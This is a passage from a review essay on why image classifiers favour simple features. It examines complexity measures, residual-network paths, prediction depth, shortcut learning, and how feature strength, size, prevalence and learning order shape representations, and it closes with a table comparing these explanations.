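This result follows partly from how the researchers chose the features. A feature with a low K is decodable at most layers, and every feature in the dictionary is present at the end, so something must carry the simple ones forward. Fel and colleagues call the finding expected. Removing parts of the network would be a stronger test. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026), a study of how models that combine images and text represent distance, set one module's contribution to zero and measured the effect on later layers. A similar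 experiment on ResNet-50 could show whether simple features survive when the later convolutions contribute nothing.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, had already removed whole blocks from trained residual networks, but they measured the effect on accuracy, not on individual features. They noted that a signal can go through or around each block, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. ResNet-50 has sixteen blocks and therefore 65,536 paths, only one of which includes every block.

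An ordinary network has a single path, so deleting any layer breaks that path. When Veit and colleagues deleted one layer from VGG, accuracy fell to chance. When they deleted one block from a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, accuracy hardly changed, except that it fell modestly if the block was one that shrinks the grid of positions. They also measured how much paths of different lengths contributed to the gradient during training, and found that most of the gradient in this network came from paths only 10 to 34 layers long.

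These paths create another problem for K, which measures where in the network a feature is decodable, not how many steps it took to compute. A feature that first becomes decodable at the twelfth block may have needed far fewer than twelve successive blocks, but it still counts in K as missing from the first eleven.

*Do ResNets Route?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such short computations. If every block changes its input only slightly, an effect that depends on several blocks acting together is a product of several small changes, so it shrinks as the changes get smaller. The proof assumes that the blocks are smooth functions, which is not strictly true of blocks with ReLUs. It also concerns the size of each block's contribution, and a small contribution may still matter for distinguishing two classes.

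*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) lists two explanations of residual networks besides the one based on their short paths. One treats each block as a small correction to its input, and the other treats the whole network as the step-by-step solution of a differential equation. All three explanations allow a feature to pass through many blocks almost unchanged.

### Complexity, training time and importance

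To find out when each feature emerged in training, Fel and colleagues saved the network after every epoch (one pass through the training images). They tried to decode the final network's features from the penultimate layer of each earlier version. The score Λ is 1 minus the average V-information over the epochs, so it is high for a feature that became decodable late in training.

K and Λ had a correlation of nearly 0.5. Complex features therefore tended to emerge later, but a linear relationship that strong explains only about a quarter of the variation. Some of the correlation may come from how the scores are defined, because a feature that is hard to decode even from the finished network's penultimate layer scores higher on both. The correlation also does not establish whether depth delays learning or early learning makes a feature easy.

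Measuring importance is simpler, because only a linear step separates the penultimate layer from the class scores. Each feature contributes its value times a fixed weight to the score, and Fel and colleagues define its importance as the average absolute value of this contribution. Importance had no visible relationship with complexity after the first epoch, but after the ninetieth, the important features were mostly simple.

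Frequency may explain part of this preference. As Fel and colleagues point out, a common feature has a higher average importance than a rare one with the same weight. Sky and grass appear in photographs of many classes, while insect legs appear in few. A network could therefore seem to prefer shallow features because they happen to be common. Comparing simple and complex features that occur equally often would help show how much of the preference is due to frequency.

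Complex features also matter more collectively than their individual scores suggest. When Fel and colleagues removed features from the network's representation, starting with the most complex, performance dropped noticeably. They call these complex features "support features", meaning that each has little influence alone but they contribute a good deal together. Features related to animals are exceptions to the trend, because they are relatively complex but the paper describes them as driving classification.

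The researchers claim that important features become simpler during training. They extracted a new dictionary of 10,000 features after each epoch and calculated K for each feature. Average K rose quickly and then levelled off, but it fell among the most important 1% of features. They compare this to sedimentation, with the network gradually moving its most useful features into earlier layers.

The evidence does not quite establish that features move to earlier layers, because the most important 1% need not be the same features at every epoch. If simple features entered this group and complex ones dropped out, its average K would fall without any feature moving. The published curve would look the same in either case. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to follow a fixed set of features across epochs and measure the K of each.

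A lower K could also mean that early layers hold the same information in a more linear form. *From Recovery to Drop-off* raises this problem for comparisons between models, since further training can change both how much of a property a model represents and how linearly it does so. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that early in training the network represents some features in a more complex way than it has to, which violates the assumption behind K. They also used only one training schedule and recommend testing how the learning rate and other settings affect the result.

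But if important features move to earlier layers, they are shallow partly because they are important. The correlation between shallowness and importance after training would then be weak evidence of which features the network favoured at the start.

### Features missing from the dictionary

The dictionary comes from the penultimate layer, so it contains only features still present there. A feature that the middle layers compute and later layers discard therefore has no K.

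Such features exist in other networks. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) probed a vision transformer for the distance between the camera and each part of the scene. Distance was most decodable in layers 5 to 8 and less so afterwards. According to the paper, estimating distance requires information from across the image, and the later layers drop spatial detail that does not help with classification. A dictionary fitted to the last layer would probably represent distance poorly or leave it out.

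Fel and colleagues cannot measure suppression for the same reason. A dictionary fitted to one of the Trifeature networks would tend to omit the non-target features that training had suppressed. The omission could also distort the measured relationship between complexity and importance. The advantage of simple features is larger than the published results suggest if the network discarded mostly complex features, and smaller if it discarded simple features that were useless for classification.

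Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the features before they look at the network. *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers* (2026) does this for networks trained on video. Its targets, from simplest to most complex, are properties of moving stripes (such as orientation and contrast), relationships between different parts of the visual field, and human actions in natural videos. The researchers fit the same kind of linear probe at every depth, so they can detect a property that appears and later fades. The disadvantage is that they decide what counts as complex, whereas K can reveal unexpected cases such as the low score for watermarks.

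### Other networks

Fel and colleagues calculated feature complexity in one ResNet-50 and used a second ResNet-50 only to check the route through the residual connections. They recommend testing other architectures and note that another dictionary method, such as a sparse autoencoder, might produce features with different properties.

A study of individual units suggests that other networks share this broad order. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled units in a ResNet-50 and four vision transformers. For each unit, an automatic method found the images that activated it most and chose the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000. In both kinds of network, colour words dominated the first layers, texture and material words were most common in the early and middle layers, and words for objects, plants and animals became the most common towards the end.

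The transformers are more informative because small receptive fields cannot explain why their object units appear late. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts may need the successive nonlinear steps that depth provides. The late appearance of these units is some of the better evidence that depth itself matters, though the order could also reflect how training distributes computation across layers.

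Their method measures something different from K. Almost no units in the last layer of the transformers had colour labels, but a linear probe might still recover colour there. The study also kept only the labels that fitted better than average for their layer, so fewer than half of the 768 units in each transformer layer kept a label. As in Network Dissection, shape had no category of its own.

### Prediction depth

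In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured depth for individual images instead of features. At each layer, they found the 30 training images whose activations were closest to the image's own and took their most common label. An image's prediction depth is the first layer at which this label matches the network's final answer and still matches it at every later layer. If the labels at four successive layers are "cat", "bird", "bird" and "bird", and the network's final answer is "bird", the prediction depth is the second of those layers.

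Prediction depth measures the layer at which an answer settles, so it does not have K's problem with averages. Baldock and colleagues avoided linear probes because logistic regression could already separate all the training images after the first convolution of one network. They tested two convolutional networks and a fully connected one on four sets of small images. Average prediction depth was lowest for pictures of clothing and highest for a set with 100 object categories, which fits the apparent difficulty of the tasks. Images with a low prediction depth tended to be learned earlier in training.

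Other measures of an example's difficulty do not involve layers. Pointwise V-information, which *Data Checklist* (2024) uses to test datasets, is higher for examples that are easier for a given class of models. It measures how usable the information in an example is, but not where in a network it becomes usable.

Neither measure identifies the feature that makes an example easy. Baldock and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 could mistake birds flying against a blue background for aeroplanes. When the network has not trained on images of this type, its prediction for them is settled in early layers and is nearly always wrong. The blue background may be responsible, which would mean that a shallow colour feature is overriding shape, but the bird's outline also resembles an aeroplane's. Changing the colour of the sky and measuring the prediction depth again would help determine whether colour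 or outline is responsible.

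## Other things that make a feature easy

In several experiments, networks relied more on one of two features that needed the same number of layers, so the number of layers can't be the only reason networks favour a feature. Making a feature stronger or larger in the input can be enough, even when it predicts the label less well than the other. Other possible reasons are how many settings of the weights compute the feature, when the network learns it and how often it occurs.

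### Stronger signals at the same depth

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two reasons a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature agrees with the label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature, whatever its predictivity. To vary the two separately, they built each input from two hidden numbers, a core feature C and a shortcut feature S. The sign of C gave the right label 90% of the time, and the sign of S did so at most as often.

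Each input is a list of 100 numbers:

x = a · S · u + b · C · v.

Here u and v are random directions of length 1, and a and b set the strengths of the two features. Raising a makes the shortcut vary more across the inputs, much as higher contrast would in an image, but leaves its predictivity unchanged.

A weighted sum of the 100 numbers can recover either feature at any strength, so neither needs a hidden layer.

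Because S and C are correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network's answers followed S than C, and subtracted the same quantity for the ideal classifier. They call the result the shortcut bias, which ranges from −1 to 1.

When both features were 90% predictive, fully connected ReLU networks favoured the stronger one. They preferred a strong enough shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature, with a shortcut bias of 0.53 in one example. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature and 85% predictive, the bias grew as the researchers added layers, although neither feature required the extra layers. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias.

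Gradient descent gives a strong feature a large head start. Early in training, a linear classifier's weight on a shortcut of strength a grows in proportion to a. The output depends on that weight multiplied by a, so the shortcut's contribution grows in proportion to a². If one feature is 64 times as strong as another, its contribution initially grows about 4,000 times as fast. Further training can correct this imbalance in a linear classifier, because it moves the classifier towards the single best set of weights.

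For a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derived a condition for the shortcut to have more influence than the core feature:

a · μ(S) > b · μ(C),

where μ is the distance of each class's average from zero and rises with predictivity. It is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The less predictive feature therefore wins if it is more than 1.24 times as strong. The proof relies on several approximations, including a simplified version of the ReLU network. It also gives only the direction of the bias, and its size could be very small near that threshold.

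The same study tested depth by passing the core feature through a random network of tanh layers before adding it to the input. When the core feature and the shortcut had equal strength, the trained networks relied more on the shortcut, which had not passed through those layers. This supports the idea that depth is one thing that makes a feature hard.

However, each random layer may not add a full layer of required computation. The random network has no offsets, so reversing the sign of C reverses the sign of its entire output. The label depends only on the sign of C, so a linear classifier might still recover it fairly well after a few random layers. Fitting a linear probe to these inputs would show how much depth the manipulation adds.

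### Larger objects

Hermann and colleagues repeated the comparison with images that contained a circle and a square. The circle's colour was the shortcut, and the square's colour was the core feature. The circle's area ranged from 400 to 2,000 pixels. When both features were 90% predictive, a ResNet-18's bias towards the circle increased with the circle's size. At four times the smallest size, the network relied too much on the circle even when its colour was less predictive.

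Both features require the network to find an object and detect its colour. Identifying the larger circle may take a larger receptive field, and therefore more layers, so needing fewer layers does not explain this preference.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, found that size could outweigh the type of feature. They made classes by pairing items from a set of three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. After training a ResNet-18 on five such classes, they showed it pairs of items from different classes and recorded which item determined its answer. Items that covered more pixels won more often. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest items, the preferences reversed. After accounting for size, they found no preference for colour, shape or texture.

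In the Trifeature experiments, by contrast, colour prevailed over shape in both networks tested. Each Trifeature object has a colour, a texture and a shape, so the network must recognise its shape across different colours and textures. Wolff and Wolff instead placed separate items side by side, so the network could learn each one as a distinct pattern. Their result shows that size matters, but it does not show that colour, shape and texture are equally easy to separate within one object.

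They also found that a feature had less influence when it varied more within a class. Randomly varying the hue of the blue circle made the network less likely to rely on the circle, even though its size stayed the same. This may help explain the Trifeature results, because random rotation changes the pixels of a shape or texture but not the colour.

However, a network can rely on a small feature over a much larger one. Wolff and Wolff reproduced an earlier experiment in which each image of a handwritten digit had one extra pixel whose position gave the label. The trained network classified these images perfectly, but without the pixel its accuracy fell to 13%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

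Wolff and Wolff then trained networks on only the digits closest to their class average. These networks learned to recognise the digits and relied less on the pixel. Depth could still explain both results. Reading a pixel at a fixed position needs no hidden layer, and a linear classifier can separate the classes more easily when the digits within each class look nearly alike. Reducing the variation may therefore have made digit identity a shallower feature too.

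### Changing the preference without retraining

Wolff and Wolff also changed the cue-conflict images, in which the texture covers the background as well as the object. They made the background plain white, then shrank the object, and tested the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 after each change.

| Change to the images | Shape bias | Images classified by either cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% |
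| Background removed | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Background removed, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| Background removed, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

Depth cannot explain the change, because the network had the same weights and number of layers throughout. The researchers attribute the change to the object's area, since halving its width and height leaves a quarter of its textured surface but half the length of its outline.

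Removing the background also makes the outline stand out against white, so part of the first increase may come from a stronger shape cue rather than a weaker texture. The experiment measures only which cue the network follows in a given test image, not which cue it found easier to learn from photographs.

Hermann and colleagues also changed the training images, using the Waterbirds dataset. The bird agreed with the label in 99% of images. As the researchers made the background more predictive, a ResNet-18 became much worse at classifying birds on the wrong background. An ideal classifier would have been far less sensitive to the change.

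The network relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, or when they removed patches of the background, turned the background grey, blurred it or added noise to it. They then froze an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and trained only a new last layer, so training could not have moved either feature to an earlier layer. The background changes affected this network too.

These manipulations isolate availability less well than the ones with hidden numbers. Removing most of the background removes information about whether it shows land or water, so the background may become less predictive as well as less available. Enlarging the bird also reveals more of its detail. The vector experiments are better evidence that strength matters on its own, while the Waterbirds results suggest that something similar happens in more natural images.

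### How much of parameter space each solution occupies

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks to sort pictures of simple objects into three classes. Each class had its own colour, size, shape and orientation, so any one of these cues was enough to label the training images. The researchers then tested the networks on images that combined values from different classes. A network that relied only on colour would match the label implied by colour every time, and the label implied by each other cue a third of the time.

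A fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer all relied almost exclusively on colour. The ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was not a cue in the training images, size took its place. The results varied little across ten sets of initial weights.

Scimeca and colleagues suggest that networks learn to rely on colour over other features because colour-based solutions fill more of parameter space, the set of all possible weight settings. If so, training is more likely to end at one of those solutions.

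To test this, they trained ResNets to rely on a particular cue, moved the weights a random distance, and retrained the networks on the ambiguous images. Networks that started from a colour solution returned to colour even after a large move. Those that started from the other solutions switched to colour more often as the move got larger. By this measure, the region around the colour solution was the largest, followed by those around shape, size and orientation. The networks' order of preference is the same, except that size comes before shape.

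The researchers also connected a colour solution to an orientation solution by a path of weight settings that all fit the ambiguous images. Most networks along this path relied on colour. This too suggests that colour solutions are more common, but one path is a small sample of a high-dimensional weight space.

The theory behind this explanation says that a network with random weights is unlikely to compute a complex function:

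p(f) ≲ 2^(−c·L(f) + d).

Here p(f) is the probability of getting the function f, L(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and c and d are constants. Nobody can calculate L(f) in general, so Scimeca and colleagues estimated it by the number of parameters a 20-layer ResNet needed to learn the training labels with less than 1% error.

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
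| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

The ranking matches the ResNet's order of preference. All these networks had the same depth and differed only in width. The number of weights in a convolution grows roughly with the square of its width, so shape needed layers about four times as wide as colour did. A feature can be hard to compute because it needs many units in each layer, not only because it needs many layers.

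The experiment does not rule out depth as a cause, since colour probably needs fewer layers than shape as well as fewer parameters. Size is a property of the whole object, yet it was easier than shape. The number of pixels that are not black largely determines size, so a global feature can still be simple to compute.

The theory only puts an upper bound on how common complex functions are, so a simple function can also be rare. It also describes networks with random weights, whereas training changes the weights by following the slope of the loss. The study did not include texture, so it cannot explain why texture was harder than shape in Trifeature.

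### Features learned early

Networks can treat an easy feature differently from a hard one even when they have to learn both. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers to compute two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was the parity of four other bits. The network learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs.

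Even so, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

Learning order explains part of the difference. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed but did not close.

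The rest seems to come from the number of ways to compute parity. Different units may respond to different combinations of the four bits, and much of this activity does not track parity. The researchers therefore measured how much variation all sixteen combinations of the four bits explained together. By this measure, a gap remained when the network had learned both features at once. It disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature had a slight lead.

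The corrected measure shows that the layer holds plenty of activity related to the hard feature's inputs, but some of that activity may not help to compute parity. The measure counts all sixteen combinations of the four bits, so it includes any information about them that survives in the layer. In the untrained network, these combinations already explained more variation than the easy feature did.

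The strength of a feature in the input had a small effect here too. In the main experiments, the researchers copied the easy bit into four input units, so that both features used the same number of inputs. Using a single copy reduced the gap slightly. The gap tended to be larger in deeper networks, while width made little difference. The training method could reverse the result. Networks trained with several common optimisers and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, eventually gave the hard feature a slightly larger share.

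### Common and rare features

Lampinen and colleagues also tested prevalence by training networks on two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind was present in half of the examples, and the other in 10%. The networks learned all four, but the rare features explained less variation than common ones of the same difficulty. The researchers suggest that a common feature receives more updates during training, so the network learns it earlier.

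Part of the effect may be arithmetic. If a feature is present in a share p of the examples and shifts the activations by a distance d, the variation it produces is

d² · p(1 − p).

If a feature shifts the activations by a distance d whenever it is present, it produces a variance of 0.25d² when it is present half of the time and 0.09d² when it is present 10% of the time. The rare feature would therefore produce 64% less variance for the same shift. Researchers would need to compare the distances to find out whether networks represent rare features more weakly.

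### Variance explained and decodability

A feature's decodability can differ greatly from the share of variation it explains. In the parity network, one feature explains about ten times as much variation as the other, yet both are perfectly decodable from the last hidden layer. The network's output layer is itself a linear classifier, and it computes both features from that layer without error.

To see how this is possible, suppose the activations are

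h = p · E · u + q · D · v + r,

where E and D are the easy and hard features, each equal to 1 or −1, and u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. The remaining activity, r, is unrelated to either feature and lies in other directions. If p² is 50, q² is 5 and the variance of r is 45, the easy feature explains 50% of the variation and the hard one explains 5%. A probe that reads only the direction v still decodes D without error. The tenfold difference in variance is only about a threefold difference in distance.

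Lampinen and colleagues kept only the directions in which the parity network's activations varied most. With two directions, the network could still output the easy feature perfectly, but it was at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. Methods that start with the largest variation are therefore more likely to find easy features. The researchers raise the same concern about dictionaries fitted to reproduce a layer's activations, because reproducing the largest variation reduces the error most.

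A feature that accounts for a large share of the variation can also have an advantage in later learning. The researchers fitted new classifiers to the hidden layer, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. This resembles the effect of strength in the experiments with hidden numbers, since the easy feature reaches the next layer as a larger signal. But linear classifiers showed the same bias, although linear models had been relatively unbiased in those experiments, so strength may not be the whole explanation.

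The image results show that a feature learned early does not necessarily explain a large share of the variation. The same researchers trained ResNets to report colour, texture and shape together, and shape explained the most variation even though the networks learned it last. Colour explained the most only briefly, at the start of training.

The later reversal in favour of colour and texture seems to come mostly from the extra objects in the images. Reducing the labels to two classes only weakened shape's advantage in the ResNets, while adding two objects irrelevant to the task reversed it. The reversal was only in variance and is little evidence about decodability, because the networks classified the features accurately in each case.

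Lampinen and colleagues consider the objection that such differences are not really biases, because easy and hard features involve different computations. They sympathise with this view but reply that the differences still bias the conclusions researchers draw from common methods of analysis. They do not think this makes the methods useless, since the easy features these methods reveal do affect the network's answers. The danger is assuming that the features with the most variation are the only important ones.

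### What each explanation predicts

The table compares these explanations with the results for colour, texture and shape under three assumptions. The first is that texture needs fewer layers than shape because it is more local, which may be wrong for complicated textures. The second is that colour and texture cover an object's surface while shape lies mainly in its contours. The third, which applies to learning order, is that a network first learns whichever feature was easiest to decode before training. The parameter estimates come from the objects Scimeca and colleagues used, not from Trifeature.

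When two Trifeature features both predict the label perfectly, networks prefer colour to shape, and shape to texture. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs classify standard cue-conflict images by texture more often than by shape, and they lose comparatively little accuracy without colour.

| What makes a feature easy | Prediction for Trifeature | Observed? | Prediction for photographs | Observed? |
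|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs few layers | Colour over shape, texture over shape | Colour yes, texture no | Heavy use of colour, texture over shape | Colour no, texture yes |
| It covers many pixels | Colour over shape, texture over shape | Colour yes, texture no | Heavy use of colour, texture over shape unless its area shrinks | Colour no, texture yes |
| It needs few parameters | Colour over shape, no prediction for texture | Yes | None without estimates for photographs | Not tested |
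| The network learns it first | Colour over shape, shape over texture | Yes | None without the order of learning | Not tested |
| It is common | No preference, since every object has all three | No | No preference, for the same reason | No |
| It predicts the label well | No preference, since both features are perfect | No | Little use of colour, no clear prediction for texture and shape | Colour yes |
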